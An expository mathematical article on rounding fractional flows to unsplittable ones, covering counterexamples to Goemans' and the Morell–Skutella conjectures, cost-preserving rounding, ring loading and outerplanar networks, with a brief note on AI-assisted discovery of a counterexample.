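This result is stronger than Goemans' conjecture because it also bounds the loads from below. It holds even if the orders start at different places, and an efficient algorithm finds the unsplittable flows. The journal version appeared online on 29 June 2026, about three weeks before Rybin's announcement.

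The proof uses exchanges that leave all loads unchanged. If two orders are both split between two parallel branches, the dispatcher can swap equal amounts of them until one order is no longer split between these branches. With several parallel roads, this is like laying the orders end to end in a line and giving each road the next stretch of it. Each road then carries parts of at most two split orders, one at each end of its stretch.

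In the delivery example, the valley road carries the first shop's 4 tonnes and 1 tonne of the second shop's order. Only the second order is split. If the dispatcher instead sends all of it through the valley one day in three, the valley road carries 7 tonnes on those days and 4 on the others, which averages 5.

For a road with two split orders, let p and q be the shares of these orders that it carries under x. The dispatcher has to coordinate the two choices:

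- If p + q is at most 1, the two orders never use the road on the same day. A day with one of them exceeds x by less than that order. On a day with neither, the road carries less than x by under d_max.
- If p + q is more than 1, at least one of the orders uses the road every day. On a day with both, the excess is at most (2 − p − q)·d_max, which is less than d_max.

Since the split orders form a chain from road to road, the dispatcher can make these choices one road at a time. Conflicts occur only between neighbours in the chain, so they cannot form a triangle.

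In a general series–parallel network, the branches can contain further branches. Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues first cut each order's route at every vertex that all its possible paths share, so that each piece runs from the start to the end of one building block. After exchanges, at most two orders are split between a block and the rest of the network, and two parallel blocks share at most one split order. This easily gives an average of unsplittable flows within 2·d_max, but reducing the bound to d_max takes a longer argument.

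Rybin's network does not allow such exchanges. Each terminal's cheap and expensive paths end in arcs that no other terminal uses, so moving any part of a demand changes the loads.

### Planar networks: choosing paths in order

A network is planar if we can draw it on a flat surface without arcs crossing. Traub and colleagues proved that in planar acyclic networks, ignoring costs, some unsplittable flow differs from x by at most d_max on every arc, above or below. They also proved that some cost-preserving unsplittable flow differs from x by at most 2·d_max on every arc.

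Both proofs decompose x into paths from the source and then select one path per terminal. The choice of decomposition matters, as an example from Traub and colleagues shows. It has three terminals, each with a demand of 2 and two paths that carry 1 unit each. For each of the eight combinations of paths, one arc lies on exactly those three paths. Every such arc carries 3 units under x, but selecting any combination puts all 6 units on its arc. With k terminals, the same construction forces an excess of k/2 times d_max.

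In a planar network, we can choose paths that never cross in the drawing, although they may touch. We number them counterclockwise around the source, by where they leave it.

The path numbers of two terminals never alternate. For example, if paths 1 and 3 lead to one terminal, paths 2 and 4 cannot both lead to another. Paths 1 and 3 enclose a region, and paths 2 and 4 start on different sides of its boundary, so they could meet only by crossing path 1 or path 3.

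The paths through any given arc also have consecutive numbers, if we count the first path as following the last. For some arcs, this holds only after we add or remove all paths to certain terminals. Adding or removing all of a terminal's paths changes the fractional and unsplittable loads by the same amount, the terminal's demand, so the difference between the loads stays the same.

It is therefore enough to bound the error on every run of consecutive paths. The algorithm goes through the paths in order and tracks the flow that x has sent so far minus the demand the algorithm has assigned so far. It selects a path if doing so keeps this difference at or above −d_max/2. Once it has selected a path to a terminal, it skips the remaining paths to that terminal. If it has skipped all but the last path to a terminal, it must select the last one.

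Even with these forced choices, the running difference stays between −d_max/2 and d_max/2, because between two paths to the same terminal, any other terminal has either all its paths or none, so its contributions cancel. The error on a run of paths is the change in this difference from start to finish, so it is at most d_max.

On Rybin's instance, where d_max/2 is 7.5, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

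| Path | Flow under x | Demand assigned | Running difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: t₃, expensive | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| 2: t₃, cheap | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: t₂, cheap | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| 4: t₁, cheap | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| 5: t₁, expensive | 10 | 15 | −6 |
| 6: t₂, expensive | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Arc (s,u) carries paths 1 to 4, (u,v) carries paths 2 to 4, and (v,w) carries paths 2 and 3. The resulting routing sends only t₂ along its cheap path and costs 60, the lowest cost of any permitted routing, though the algorithm ignores costs.

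### Adding costs doubles the allowance

To preserve cost, Traub and colleagues round the shares gradually. They first round each share to a multiple of a very small fraction, such as 1/1024. For each terminal, they round down the share of every path except the cheapest, which receives the remainder, so the cost cannot rise.

Each terminal now has an even number of paths whose shares are odd multiples of 1/1024. The algorithm pairs these paths and moves 1/1024 of the demand from one path in each pair to the other, which makes every share a multiple of 1/512. It chooses which path gains by applying the method for planar networks without costs, treating each pair as a terminal whose demand is split evenly between the two paths.

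Reversing every move gives errors of the same size and the opposite change in cost, so at least one of the two options does not raise the cost. The algorithm takes that option, then repeats the step with 1/512, 1/256 and so on, until every share is 0 or 1.

The last step changes the running difference by at most d_max/2, the one before by at most d_max/4, and so on back to the first, so the changes total less than d_max. Because there are only finitely many possible selections, the first rounding does not affect the final bound if the initial fraction is small enough. The running difference therefore stays within d_max, and the error on a run of paths stays within 2·d_max.

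For Rybin's instance, this allowance is 30 units. Even the routing that sends all three demands along their cheap paths exceeds x by only 26 units, so the larger allowance permits all eight routings.

Traub and colleagues explained why their method would not give a bound of d_max with costs. Suppose a terminal has a free path and an expensive path, and x sends a tiny share of the demand along the free path and the rest along the expensive one. Only the free path is cost-preserving. If the free path comes first in the numbering, the running difference immediately reaches almost −d_max, so no algorithm can keep the difference within d_max/2.

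They also ruled out a better bound for the half-and-half splits. In their example, paths 1 and 6 lead to a terminal with demand 2, paths 2 and 5 to one with demand 1, and paths 3 and 4 to one with demand 2. If every share is 1/2, every selection has an error of at least 1.5 on some run of consecutive paths. Repeated halving would give a bound of d_max only if the error were at most 1.

These examples did not rule out other methods, and Traub and colleagues described their theorems as a further positive sign for the conjecture. Rybin's counterexample uses a planar network, so no method can guarantee the d_max bound with costs on all planar networks.

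### A planar counterexample

Rybin's network can be drawn without crossings, with s, u, v and w on a horizontal line. Vertex t₁ is above the line, with its arcs from s and v, and t₂ is higher up, with its arcs from s and w passing over those of t₁. Vertex t₃ is below the line, with its arcs from u and w.

Goemans' conjecture therefore fails even for planar acyclic networks. The violation constant for this class is at least 9/8, by the earlier calculation on Rybin's network, and at most 2. The upper bound also applies to planar networks with cycles, since removing flow around cycles and deleting empty arcs leaves a planar acyclic network.

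In planar acyclic networks, an allowance of d_max is not always enough when the unsplittable flow must preserve cost. Without the cost requirement, there is always an unsplittable flow whose load on every arc is at most d_max above or below that of the fractional flow. Bérczi and colleagues disproved this two-sided statement for general acyclic networks in August 2026.

The journal version of the planar paper, which Ge and colleagues list as *Single-source unsplittable flows in planar and bounded-genus graphs*, appeared online on the day of Rybin's announcement. It also covers networks of bounded genus. A network's genus is the smallest number of handles a surface needs for the network to be drawn on it without crossings. The genus is 0 for a planar network and 1 for a network that needs the surface of a doughnut.

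The planar argument does not carry over directly to such surfaces. It relies on two paths with the same endpoints separating one side of the drawing from the other, but a closed curve around a doughnut may not divide the surface in two. The original conjecture fails for planar networks, which have genus 0, so it also fails for any class of networks defined only by a limit on genus.

### How close the proved and refuted cases are

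Each terminal in Rybin's network has exactly two arcs. Afrasyab removes each terminal and joins its two neighbours, which connects s to v, s to w, and u to w. If directions are ignored, these three links and the three trunk arcs form K₄, the complete graph on the four vertices s, u, v and w.

No series–parallel digraph contains K₄, even with some of K₄'s edges replaced by longer paths. Any two corners of K₄ have three separate connections between them, but each building block of a series–parallel digraph meets the rest of the network only at its two ends. All four corners would therefore have to lie in one block, with the rest of the network adding at most one connection between that block's ends. Repeating this argument on smaller and smaller blocks leaves a single arc and one extra connection, which cannot contain K₄.

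The series–parallel theorem requires a common end, whereas the terminals of a single-source network are often dead ends. The theorem still covers every network contained in a series–parallel digraph, because we can add the missing arcs and give them no flow. Loads on the added arcs are never negative and must average zero, so none of the unsplittable flows being averaged can use them.

Ge and colleagues obtained 18 networks by adding three shortcuts to the tree inside Rybin's network. Two of them can produce a counterexample, and the conjecture is proved for the other 16. Checking all 18 shows that only those two contain K₄. The four-terminal counterexample that does not contain Rybin's directed network also contains K₄.

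Among directed networks in general, however, some contain K₄ and still satisfy the conjecture. One example has a factory, three warehouses and three customers, each of whom can use a different pair of warehouses. Like Rybin's network, it has seven vertices and nine arcs, and it becomes K₄ when we remove each customer and join its two neighbours. Shmoys–Tardos rounding proves the conjecture for this network, whatever the demands and costs. The two networks differ in the arcs that don't touch a customer, which form a chain from s to w in Rybin's network but here run from the factory to each warehouse.

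The series–parallel theorem also does not cover some networks without K₄. The smallest example is a bridge with arcs s → a, s → b, a → b, a → t and b → t. It cannot contain K₄ because it has five arcs and K₄ has six edges. No vertex between s and t lies on every route, so the bridge is not a series composition. It is not a parallel composition either, because removing s and t leaves a and b connected. The same reasoning shows that no larger series–parallel digraph contains it.

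The bridge is planar and acyclic, so a cost-preserving routing within 2·d_max always exists. Whether d_max is enough for every single-source network without K₄ appears to be open.

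## The conjecture with upper and lower bounds, and its counterexample

An unsplittable flow that satisfies the 1999 theorem can still leave an arc empty that was busy under x. A carrier that has promised a minimum volume on some links needs a bound from below as well. Morell and Skutella conjectured that for every fractional flow x on an acyclic network, there is an unsplittable flow with loads y such that

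x(a) − d_max ≤ y(a) ≤ x(a) + d_max for every arc a.

This is the Morell–Skutella conjecture. Morell and Skutella also proposed a stronger form, in which, for every choice of costs, some unsplittable flow within these bounds is also cost-preserving. Like Goemans' conjecture, the stronger form has an equivalent version without costs, in which x is an average of unsplittable flows within these bounds.

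Both statements are false. Rybin's instance disproves the stronger form, and a different network, published in August 2026, disproves the conjecture without costs.

### Why the network must be acyclic

For Goemans' conjecture, we could remove flow around cycles because this only lowers the loads. With lower bounds, this step no longer works, because an unsplittable flow close to the reduced flow may be far below x on the arcs of a cycle that we emptied.

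Traub and colleagues give an example with one terminal of demand d and two routes, each of which passes its own triangle of arcs. The fractional flow sends d/2 along each route and circulates around both triangles, so that every triangle arc carries (λ + 1)·d. An unsplittable flow can take only one route, so it leaves the other triangle empty and falls short of the fractional flow by (λ + 1)·d on each of that triangle's arcs. Since λ can be any positive number, no fixed multiple of d_max bounds the shortfall on networks with cycles.

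One could instead specify minimum loads and ask an algorithm either to come close to them or to report that no unsplittable flow meets them. Traub and colleagues show that this is NP-hard on networks with cycles. They start from the problem of finding two paths with no common vertex, one from p₁ to q₁ and the other from p₂ to q₂. They add an arc from q₁ to p₂, make p₁ the source, and attach k terminals with demand 1 to q₂. If the two paths exist, all k demands can use the new arc, and otherwise none can. An algorithm that guaranteed a minimum load of k on this arc with an error of less than k would therefore solve the two-path problem, which is NP-complete in general but solvable in polynomial time on acyclic networks.

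### What Morell and Skutella proved

Morell and Skutella proved the lower bound on its own. On every acyclic network, some unsplittable flow satisfies y(a) ≥ x(a) − d_max on every arc.

A smaller multiple of d_max would not be enough. Suppose three shops order 1 tonne each, and the depot can reach each shop through any of four warehouses. If x divides every order equally among the warehouses, each warehouse receives 3/4 of a tonne. Three unsplit orders can use at most three warehouses, so at least one warehouse receives nothing, which is 3/4 of a tonne less than under x. With k shops and k + 1 warehouses, this shortfall is k/(k + 1) of a tonne, which approaches d_max, here 1 tonne, as k grows.

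The proof starts with any unsplittable flow and reroutes one demand at a time. Each step picks a demand and a vertex v on its path such that every arc a on the path from s to v carries at least x(a). It then replaces this part with any other path from s to v. The arcs that lose the demand carried at least x(a) before, so they still carry at least x(a) − d_max. The difficult part is proving that such steps can bring any chosen arc up to x(a) or more. Once an arc reaches that level, no later step can push it below x(a) − d_max, so the procedure can handle the arcs one at a time.

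Morell and Skutella's proof of the 1999 theorem instead moves demands onto paths whose arcs carry at most x(a). Neither procedure controls both bounds. The one that protects the lower bound may move a demand onto arcs that are already overloaded, and the one that protects the upper bound may move a demand off arcs that already carry too little flow.

Morell and Skutella also constructed an example in which the original 1999 algorithm leaves the flow on an arc arbitrarily far below its value in x, and they concluded that the algorithm's techniques could not handle lower bounds. Rohwedder and Svensson later showed that the techniques can, by adapting the algorithm.

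The lower bound is also useful when a planner can repeat deliveries. If every arc carries at least d_max/2 under x, then three copies of every order can always be routed unsplittably with at least x(a) on each arc a. The tripled flow puts 3x(a) on arc a, and rounding removes at most d_max, which is at most 2x(a), so at least x(a) remains.

For both directions at once, with arbitrary demands, Morell and Skutella proved that some unsplittable flow satisfies

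x(a)/2 − d_max ≤ y(a) ≤ 2x(a) + d_max on every arc.

The proof adapts Skutella's algorithm so that no arc loses more than half its flow when the demands shrink. Of any two shrunken demands, the smaller divides the larger, so the two-sided conjecture is true for them. The resulting bounds for the original demands are loose on busy arcs. An arc that carries 100·d_max under x could end up with between 49·d_max and 201·d_max.

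### What Rybin's instance refutes

The stronger form of the conjecture contains Goemans' conjecture for acyclic networks. Rybin's network is acyclic, so it refutes the stronger form immediately.

It doesn't refute the conjecture without costs. Suppose t₂ takes its cheap path and the other two terminals take their expensive ones:

| Arc | Load x(a) | Unsplit load y(a) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
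| (s,u) | 24 | 25 | +1 |
| (u,v) | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| (v,w) | 9 | 10 | +1 |
| (v,t₁) | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| (w,t₂) | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| (w,t₃) | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| (s,t₁) | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| (s,t₂) | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| (u,t₃) | 10 | 15 | +5 |

The bounds allow the flow on each arc to differ from x by up to 15 in either direction, and the routing differs by at most 6 on any arc. It fails only on cost, which is 60, compared with 58 for x.

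Changing the demands or the flow on this network wouldn't produce a counterexample to the Morell–Skutella conjecture either, because the network is planar and Traub and colleagues proved that the two-sided bounds can always be met on planar networks. A counterexample therefore needs a nonplanar network.

### The network of August 2026

Bérczi and colleagues constructed a family of such networks, one for each whole number k ≥ 4. Each network consists of k identical gadgets between the source s and a common vertex z, and k + 1 central terminals supplied through z. Every central terminal has the maximum demand, d_max = 8k.

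A gadget has a left line and a right line from s to z. It also has three terminals of its own: L and R, with demand 8k each, and M, with demand 6k − 2. Either line can serve each of these terminals.

Each line has three consecutive arcs, which we can call the entry, middle and exit arcs. After the entry arc, a direct arc leads to the terminal on the same side, which is L for the left line and R for the right. After the middle arc, a branch leaves the line and then divides, with one arc to M and another to the terminal on the opposite side. The fractional flow is the same on both lines:

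| Arc | Demands that can use it | Load under x | Load for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | central terminals, L, R, M | 15k + 3 | 63 |
| Direct arc | terminal on the same side | 2k + 2 | 10 |
| Middle | central terminals, M, terminal on the opposite side | 13k + 1 | 53 |
| Branch | M, terminal on the opposite side | 9k − 3 | 33 |
| Exit | central terminals | 4k + 4 | 20 |

For k = 4, there are four gadgets and five central terminals. L, R and every central terminal have demand 32, and M has demand 22. The flow x sends L 10 units from the left line and 22 from the right, sends R 22 from the left and 10 from the right, and sends M 11 from each. The eight exit arcs carry 20 units each, and their total of 160 equals the combined demand of the five central terminals.

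### Five terminals and four gadgets

Suppose some unsplittable flow for k = 4 stays within 32 units of x on every arc. Then no exit arc can carry two central terminals, because they would put 64 units on an arc that carries 20 under x. With five central terminals and four gadgets, at least one gadget has a central terminal on each of its two lines.

That gadget still has to serve L, R and M. It is symmetric, so we can assume that it serves M from the left line. Four cases remain:

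| L served from | R served from | Arc outside the bounds | Load under x | Unsplit load | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | left entry | 63 | 118 | +55 |
| left | right | right branch | 33 | 0 | −33 |
| right | left | left middle | 53 | 86 | +33 |
| right | right | right entry | 63 | 96 | +33 |

In the second row, for instance, L and R use their direct arcs and M uses the left branch, so nothing uses the right branch. In the third row, the left middle arc carries the demands of a central terminal, R, and M, which total 32 + 32 + 22 = 86 units.

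Every case breaks a bound, so each gadget can let through at most one central terminal. Four gadgets therefore cannot serve all five central terminals. This contradiction disproves the Morell–Skutella conjecture by a margin of one unit, 33 against 32.

For general k, the same four cases force a difference of at least 9k − 3 on some arc. Relative to the largest demand, this is

(9k − 3)/(8k) = 9/8 − 3/(8k).

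At k = 3, the forced difference and d_max are both 24, so the construction needs k ≥ 4. Their ratio is about 1.03 for k = 4 and 1.09 for k = 10, and it approaches 9/8 as k grows.

This family cannot force more than 9k − 3. A gadget with one central terminal can be routed within this bound. If that terminal uses the left line, the gadget can serve R from the left and L and M from the right. For k = 4, the flow on each arc then differs from x by at most 21. Routing one gadget as in the third row and the others in this way gives a maximum difference of exactly 33. The same routing works for larger k.

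### How the two counterexamples differ

Both counterexamples use a fractional flow that takes slightly more than one of several mutually exclusive options. In Rybin's instance, the shares on the low-cost paths add up to 16/15, but a permitted routing can use only one of these paths. In the new network, each gadget carries the equivalent of 1 + 1/k central terminals under the fractional flow x, but a permitted routing can send only one through. A routing can always avoid the conflict in Rybin's instance by using higher-cost paths. The new network has no other route for the extra central terminal, so the contradiction doesn't depend on costs.

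The counterexample depends on imposing both bounds. If one gadget follows the second row and the other three each carry one central terminal as described above, no load exceeds x by more than 23, and the only arc outside the bounds is the empty branch. If that gadget follows the third row instead, no load falls more than 20 below x, and the only violation is the overload on the left middle arc. The instance is therefore consistent with both one-sided theorems.

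The counterexample is also consistent with Goemans' conjecture, whatever the costs. For k = 4, we can show this by writing x as an average of routings that respect the upper bound. In each routing, one of the four gadgets, chosen at random, lets through two central terminals, and the other three let through one each.

- The gadget with two central terminals serves L from the left, R from the right, and M from a random side.
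- A gadget with one central terminal sends it along a random line. With probability 11/12, it serves L from the right, R from the left, and M from the line without the central terminal. Otherwise it serves L from the left, R from the right, and M from a random side.

L receives its goods from the left with probability 1/4 + (3/4)·(1/12) = 5/16, which matches its share of 10/32 under x. The other averages match too, and no load exceeds x by more than 23. At least one of these routings therefore costs no more than x. This calculation, which is not in Bérczi and colleagues' paper, shows that their network could not have replaced Rybin's. Rybin's could not have replaced theirs either.

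The planar theorem implies that the new network cannot be drawn without crossings, and a single gadget is enough to confirm this. The end vertices of the left entry arc, the left branch and the right middle arc form one group, and those of the right entry arc, the right branch and the left middle arc form another. Each vertex in one group connects to every vertex in the other, either by a single arc or through s, z or one of the gadget's terminals, and no two connections share an intermediate vertex. These nine connections form K₃,₃, one of the two basic nonplanar graphs.

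### The role of AI

Bérczi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5 to look for proof strategies and counterexamples, partly through custom software built around the models. They write that AI discovered the counterexample to the Morell–Skutella conjecture, which they then simplified. AI also found their counterexample to a special case of the conjecture in scheduling. They checked and rewrote every AI-generated proof and take full responsibility for the paper.

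### Would twice the allowance be enough?

Bérczi and colleagues close by asking whether the conjecture becomes true with 2·d_max in place of d_max. Their network is far from ruling this out, since it never forces a difference of more than 9/8 of d_max. No proof or counterexample appears to have been published by early December 2026. A counterexample would need a non-planar network and demands that do not all divide one another, because the original bound of d_max holds in the planar and divisible cases.

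It isn't known whether any constant multiple of d_max works for all acyclic networks. Even for the special case of scheduling n jobs on m machines, the best known bound, given by Liu and Reis (2025) in *Weighted Chairman Assignment and Flow-Time Scheduling*, is the smaller of 2m and O(√log n), times the largest demand. This is constant only if m is fixed. A constant for all acyclic networks would also imply that a constant violation is possible with costs, because Swamy and colleagues showed how to turn two-sided bounds into cost-preserving ones with twice the error.

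## Adding a cost guarantee to a rounding method that ignores costs

A planner whose rounding method ignores costs can first replace the fractional flow x with a cheaper one nearby, then round that. Rounding may use up some of the savings, but Swamy and colleagues proved in October 2025 that the result never costs more than x, provided the method limits both how far loads rise and how far they fall. The routing may differ from x by twice as much as the method normally allows.

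The idea comes from *Approximating Min-Cost Chain-Constrained Spanning Trees* by Linhares and Swamy (2016). They wanted low-cost spanning trees (sets of edges that connect all vertices without forming a cycle) that respect limits on how many edges leave each of several nested sets of vertices. An algorithm by Olver and Zenklusen exceeded these limits by at most a factor of 9 but ignored costs. Linhares and Swamy used it to find trees that cost at most twice the optimum and exceed the limits by at most a factor of 18. They also proved that if a rounding method's error is at most Δ in both directions, it is possible to round without raising the cost while missing the limits by at most 2Δ. Swamy and colleagues extended this last result to unsplittable flows and gave it a shorter proof.

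### What the rounding method must satisfy

The error of a rounding method is the list of differences between the new and old loads on each arc. The theorem requires a fixed set R that contains the error for every input. R must include the zero error and be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two errors in R is also in R. If a method changes no load by more than C·d_max, then R is the set of all lists with entries between −C·d_max and C·d_max.

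The method must also be face-preserving, meaning that every inequality in the fractional problem that holds with equality for the input also holds with equality for the output. For flows, the only inequalities require loads to be nonnegative, so the unsplittable flow must not use any arc that is empty in the fractional flow. Any rounding method for flows satisfies this if the planner deletes the empty arcs first.

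Linhares and Swamy assumed that every solution is a corner of the polytope of fractional solutions. Unsplittable flows need not be corners. For example, if two demands of 1 can each use either of two parallel arcs, sending one along each gives loads of (1, 1), the midpoint between (2, 0) and (0, 2). Swamy and colleagues showed that the argument works without this assumption.

### The two steps

Given x and the costs, the algorithm does the following:

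1. Among all fractional flows y for which x − y lies in R, find a cheapest one, y*.
2. Round y* with the given method to get an unsplittable flow z.

In the delivery example, x sends 5 tonnes over each road and costs 20 euros. Suppose a rounding method changes the load on each road by at most 4 tonnes. If we apply it directly to x, it could put 3, 4, 6 or 7 tonnes on the valley road, and the routings that put 3 or 4 tonnes there cost more than 20 euros.

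The algorithm instead starts by moving 4 tonnes from the mountain to the valley, which gives loads of 9 and 1 and a cost of 12 euros. The unsplittable flows within 4 tonnes of these loads send 6, 7 or 10 tonnes through the valley and cost 18, 16 or 10 euros. Whichever one the method returns is cheaper than x. The last one differs from x by 5 tonnes, more than the method's own limit of 4.

The face-preserving condition matters when the first step empties an arc. Suppose x sends 8 tonnes through the valley and 2 over the mountain, at a cost of 14 euros. The first step moves all 10 tonnes to the valley. A method that could still use the empty mountain road might return loads of 6 and 4 tonnes, which are within its limit but cost 18 euros.

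### Why the cost does not rise

The bound on the error follows directly from the two steps. Both z − y* and x − y* lie in R, and

z − x = (z − y*) − (x − y*),

so the total error is a difference of two members of R. The set of all such differences is written R − R. If R allows changes of up to C·d_max in either direction, R − R allows changes of up to 2C·d_max.

For the cost, take a small step from y* in the direction away from z:

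ȳ = y* + ε(y* − z), with ε > 0.

This is still a fractional flow if ε is small enough. It meets the demands because y* and z both do, and no load is negative because z only uses arcs that have positive load in y*.

Now average ȳ with x:

ŷ = (ȳ + εx)/(1 + ε) = y* + (ε/(1 + ε))·(x − z).

As an average of two fractional flows, ŷ is a fractional flow too. It also satisfies

x − ŷ = ((x − y*) + ε(z − y*))/(1 + ε),

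which is a weighted average of two members of R and therefore lies in R. So ŷ was one of the candidates in the first step, and it can't be cheaper than y*. But the formula for ŷ shows that its cost is the cost of y* plus ε/(1 + ε) times the difference between the costs of x and z. This difference therefore cannot be negative, and z costs no more than x.

Linhares and Swamy's original proof uses prices instead, which shows more clearly why limiting how far loads fall helps with costs. Suppose the first step lets the load on each arc a rise by at most Δ(a). Linear programming duality gives each arc a price π(a) ≥ 0, which is positive only where y* reaches its limit. When these prices are added to the ordinary costs, y* and z cost the same. So z can have a higher ordinary cost than y* only if it carries less on the priced arcs. If no load falls by more than Δ(a), the extra cost is at most Σ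 π(a)·Δ(a), and y* costs less than x by at least this amount.

The proof uses the method's limit on falling loads to control the cost and its limit on rising loads to control the congestion. The two limits can differ. If rounding raises loads by at most U·d_max and lowers them by at most L·d_max, the theorem gives a cost-preserving routing with an excess of at most (U + L)·d_max.

### The algorithm on Rybin's instance

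Rybin's network is planar, so a rounding method with a limit of d_max = 15 in both directions exists for it. One cheapest flow in the first step sends 10, 10 and 9 units along the cheap paths to t₁, t₂ and t₃. It costs 22, compared with 58 for x. Since t₂'s whole demand is now on its cheap path, the rounding must leave it there, and four routings remain:

| Terminals on cheap paths | Within 15 units of y*? | Cost | Largest excess over x |
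|---|---|---|---|
| t₂ | no | 60 | 6 |
| t₁, t₂ | yes | 30 | 16 |
| t₂, t₃ | yes | 30 | 16 |
| t₁, t₂, t₃ | yes | 0 | 26 |

The routing that costs 60 fails only because its load on (u,v) is too low, at 10 units instead of 29. A method that limited only how far loads rise could return this routing and exceed the budget. The other three routings cost less than x and stay within the theorem's allowance of 30 units, but all exceed the conjecture's limit of 15.

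### Accepting a higher cost for a smaller violation

If costs are nonnegative, a planner can give up part of the cost guarantee to reduce the violation. Choose a number λ between 0 and 1, and in the first step require x − y to lie in λR, the set R shrunk by the factor λ. With different weights in the average, the same proof gives

cost of z ≤ (cost of x − (1 − λ)·cost of y*)/λ ≤ (cost of x)/λ.

The error then lies in R − λR, so a two-sided limit of C·d_max gives a violation of at most (1 + λ)·C·d_max. For example, setting λ = 1/2 allows the cost to double and reduces the violation from 2C·d_max to 1.5C·d_max.

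In the delivery example with λ = 1/2, the first step moves only 2 tonnes, which gives loads of 7 and 3 at a cost of 16 euros. The sharper of the two bounds is then (20 − 8)/0.5 = 24 euros. The rounding can reach this cost by sending 3 tonnes through the valley and 7 over the mountain.

### Why the 1999 theorem is not enough

For acyclic networks, the theorem turns any two-sided bound of C·d_max without costs into a cost-preserving bound of 2C·d_max. Traub and colleagues proved that C = 1 is possible on planar acyclic networks, which gives a cost-preserving bound of 2·d_max. They had already obtained this bound by repeated halving, but the newer algorithm makes only one call to the method that ignores costs.

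The Dinitz–Garg–Goemans theorem holds for every network, but it limits only how far loads can rise. The corresponding set R therefore has no lower limit, so R − R contains every possible error and places no limit on the final loads.

For example, suppose a depot supplies k + 1 shops at one junction, each ordering 1 tonne. One cheap road and k expensive roads lead to the junction, and x sends 1 tonne over each. The first step may lower any load by d_max and raise others without limit, so it moves everything to the cheap road. That road then carries k·d_max more than under x. Rounding doesn't correct this, because no order is still split.

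A method that limits only how far loads fall, such as the one behind Morell and Skutella's lower bound, has the opposite problem. The first step raises no load by more than d_max, but the rounding that follows may overload an arc by any amount.

Morell and Skutella's bound between x(a)/2 − d_max and 2x(a) + d_max limits the error in both directions, but the permitted error grows with the load, so no fixed set R describes it. Blauth and Zenklusen (2026), in *A Framework for Cost-Preserving Rounding with Applications to Laminar Thin Trees*, developed a different method for errors that grow in this way. It requires a face-preserving rounding that keeps at least a fraction α of any nonnegative prize attached to the solution. If this rounding multiplies loads by at most β, the method produces a cost-preserving rounding that multiplies them by at most β/α. The method also allows an additive error,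 which it leaves unchanged.

Blauth and Zenklusen also proved the converse, that every problem with a cost-preserving solution of this kind has such a rounding. They used the method to find spanning trees that cost no more than the fractional solution and whose load on certain cuts is at most 26 times that of the fractional solution. For unsplittable flows, Skutella's bound of 2x(a) + d_max is already a cost-preserving guarantee of the same form.

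### What remains after the disproofs

Swamy and colleagues meant to apply their theorem to the Morell–Skutella conjecture, which is the case C = 1 for all acyclic networks. The theorem is still valid, but the conjecture is false.

A larger constant would still be useful. Bérczi and colleagues leave open whether C = 2 is possible. If it is, every network has a cost-preserving unsplittable flow with an excess of at most 4·d_max. (For networks with cycles, one first removes the flow around them.) Their counterexamples rule out any C below 9/8, so this method cannot guarantee an excess below 9/4·d_max with the same limit in both directions. Using a different limit for each direction might do better, because only the sum of the two matters.

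The counterexamples don't rule out the result that Swamy and colleagues hoped to prove, that every acyclic network has a cost-preserving unsplittable flow within 2·d_max of x in both directions. Proving this would also settle the question for C = 2, since one could ignore the costs.

Bérczi and colleagues also apply the cost theorem to a related problem about matroid bases, which generalize spanning trees. If the conjectured bound without costs holds there, the theorem again gives a cost-preserving bound with twice the error.

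### Ring loading

One application in the 2025 paper, to the ring loading problem, doesn't depend on any conjecture. In this problem, the network is an undirected cycle, and each demand has its own pair of endpoints. An unsplittable routing sends each demand either clockwise or counterclockwise, while a fractional routing can split it between the two directions. The problem arose in the 1990s from the design of telecommunication rings.

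Schrijver, Seymour and Winkler proved that an excess of 1.5·d_max over the fractional load is always enough, and conjectured that d_max would suffice. *A note on the ring loading problem* (Skutella, 2014) disproved the conjecture with an instance that requires 1.1·d_max, and lowered the upper bound to 19/14·d_max, or about 1.36·d_max. *An Improved Upper Bound for the Ring Loading Problem* (Däubel, 2019) lowered it to 1.3·d_max. None of these bounds takes costs into account.

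Swamy and colleagues used Däubel's result to derive a polynomial-time algorithm whose routing costs no more than x and exceeds x by at most 2.6·d_max on any edge. The trade-off applies here too, so at twice the cost the excess is at most 1.95·d_max.

Like the 1999 theorem, Däubel's bound limits only how far loads rise, but on a ring it can be turned into a two-sided bound. Two demands cross if their endpoints alternate around the ring. If two split demands don't cross, the planner can shift equal amounts of both until one is no longer split, without raising any load or the cost. Once a demand travels in only one direction, the planner fixes its route and sets it aside. All remaining demands then cross one another.

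With k such demands, the ring has 2k endpoints and, after merging the edges between neighboring endpoints, 2k edges. Every demand separates each edge from the one directly opposite, so it uses exactly one of the two whichever way it travels. The loads on two opposite edges therefore add up to the total demand. If the load on one edge rises, the load on the opposite edge falls by the same amount, so a limit on how much the load on any edge can rise also limits how much it can fall.

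The smallest case has four vertices, numbered 1 to 4 around the ring, with a demand of 1 between vertices 1 and 3 and another between 2 and 4. If both demands are split equally, every edge carries 1 unit. In any unsplittable routing, the two paths share exactly one edge. That edge carries 2 units and the opposite edge carries none, so the excess and the shortfall both equal d_max.

The usual goal in papers on ring loading is to minimize the largest load, which amounts to giving every edge the same capacity. But the cost theorem needs a separate limit for each edge. Swamy and colleagues enforce these limits with dummy demands. If an edge has capacity u and the largest capacity is U, they divide the edge into two halves and give each half enough dummy demands to fill U − u. A dummy demand that goes the long way around the ring uses the other half, so at least one half always carries a dummy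 load of U − u or more. The real demands therefore still face the edge's original limit.

The bound of 13/5 still appears to be the best known with costs. In June 2026, *Pinning on Tight Cuts* gave 1.1 and 1.3 as the current lower and upper bounds for ring loading without costs. Any reduction in the upper bound of 1.3 would reduce the bound with costs by twice as much.

### Outerplanar networks

Recent progress has mainly been on outerplanar networks, such as a ring with some non-crossing chords. These networks can be drawn without crossings so that every vertex lies on the outer boundary. As in ring loading, the edges are undirected and each demand has its own two endpoints.

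Shapley and Shmoys proved a bound in 2024 that grows with the logarithm of the number of regions in the drawing. *Unsplittable Multicommodity Flows in Outerplanar Graphs* (Alemán Espinosa and Kumar, 2025) gave the first constant bound by reducing the problem to a series of ring loading problems. The constant is 1 more than twice the constant for rings, which makes it 3.6 with Däubel's result.

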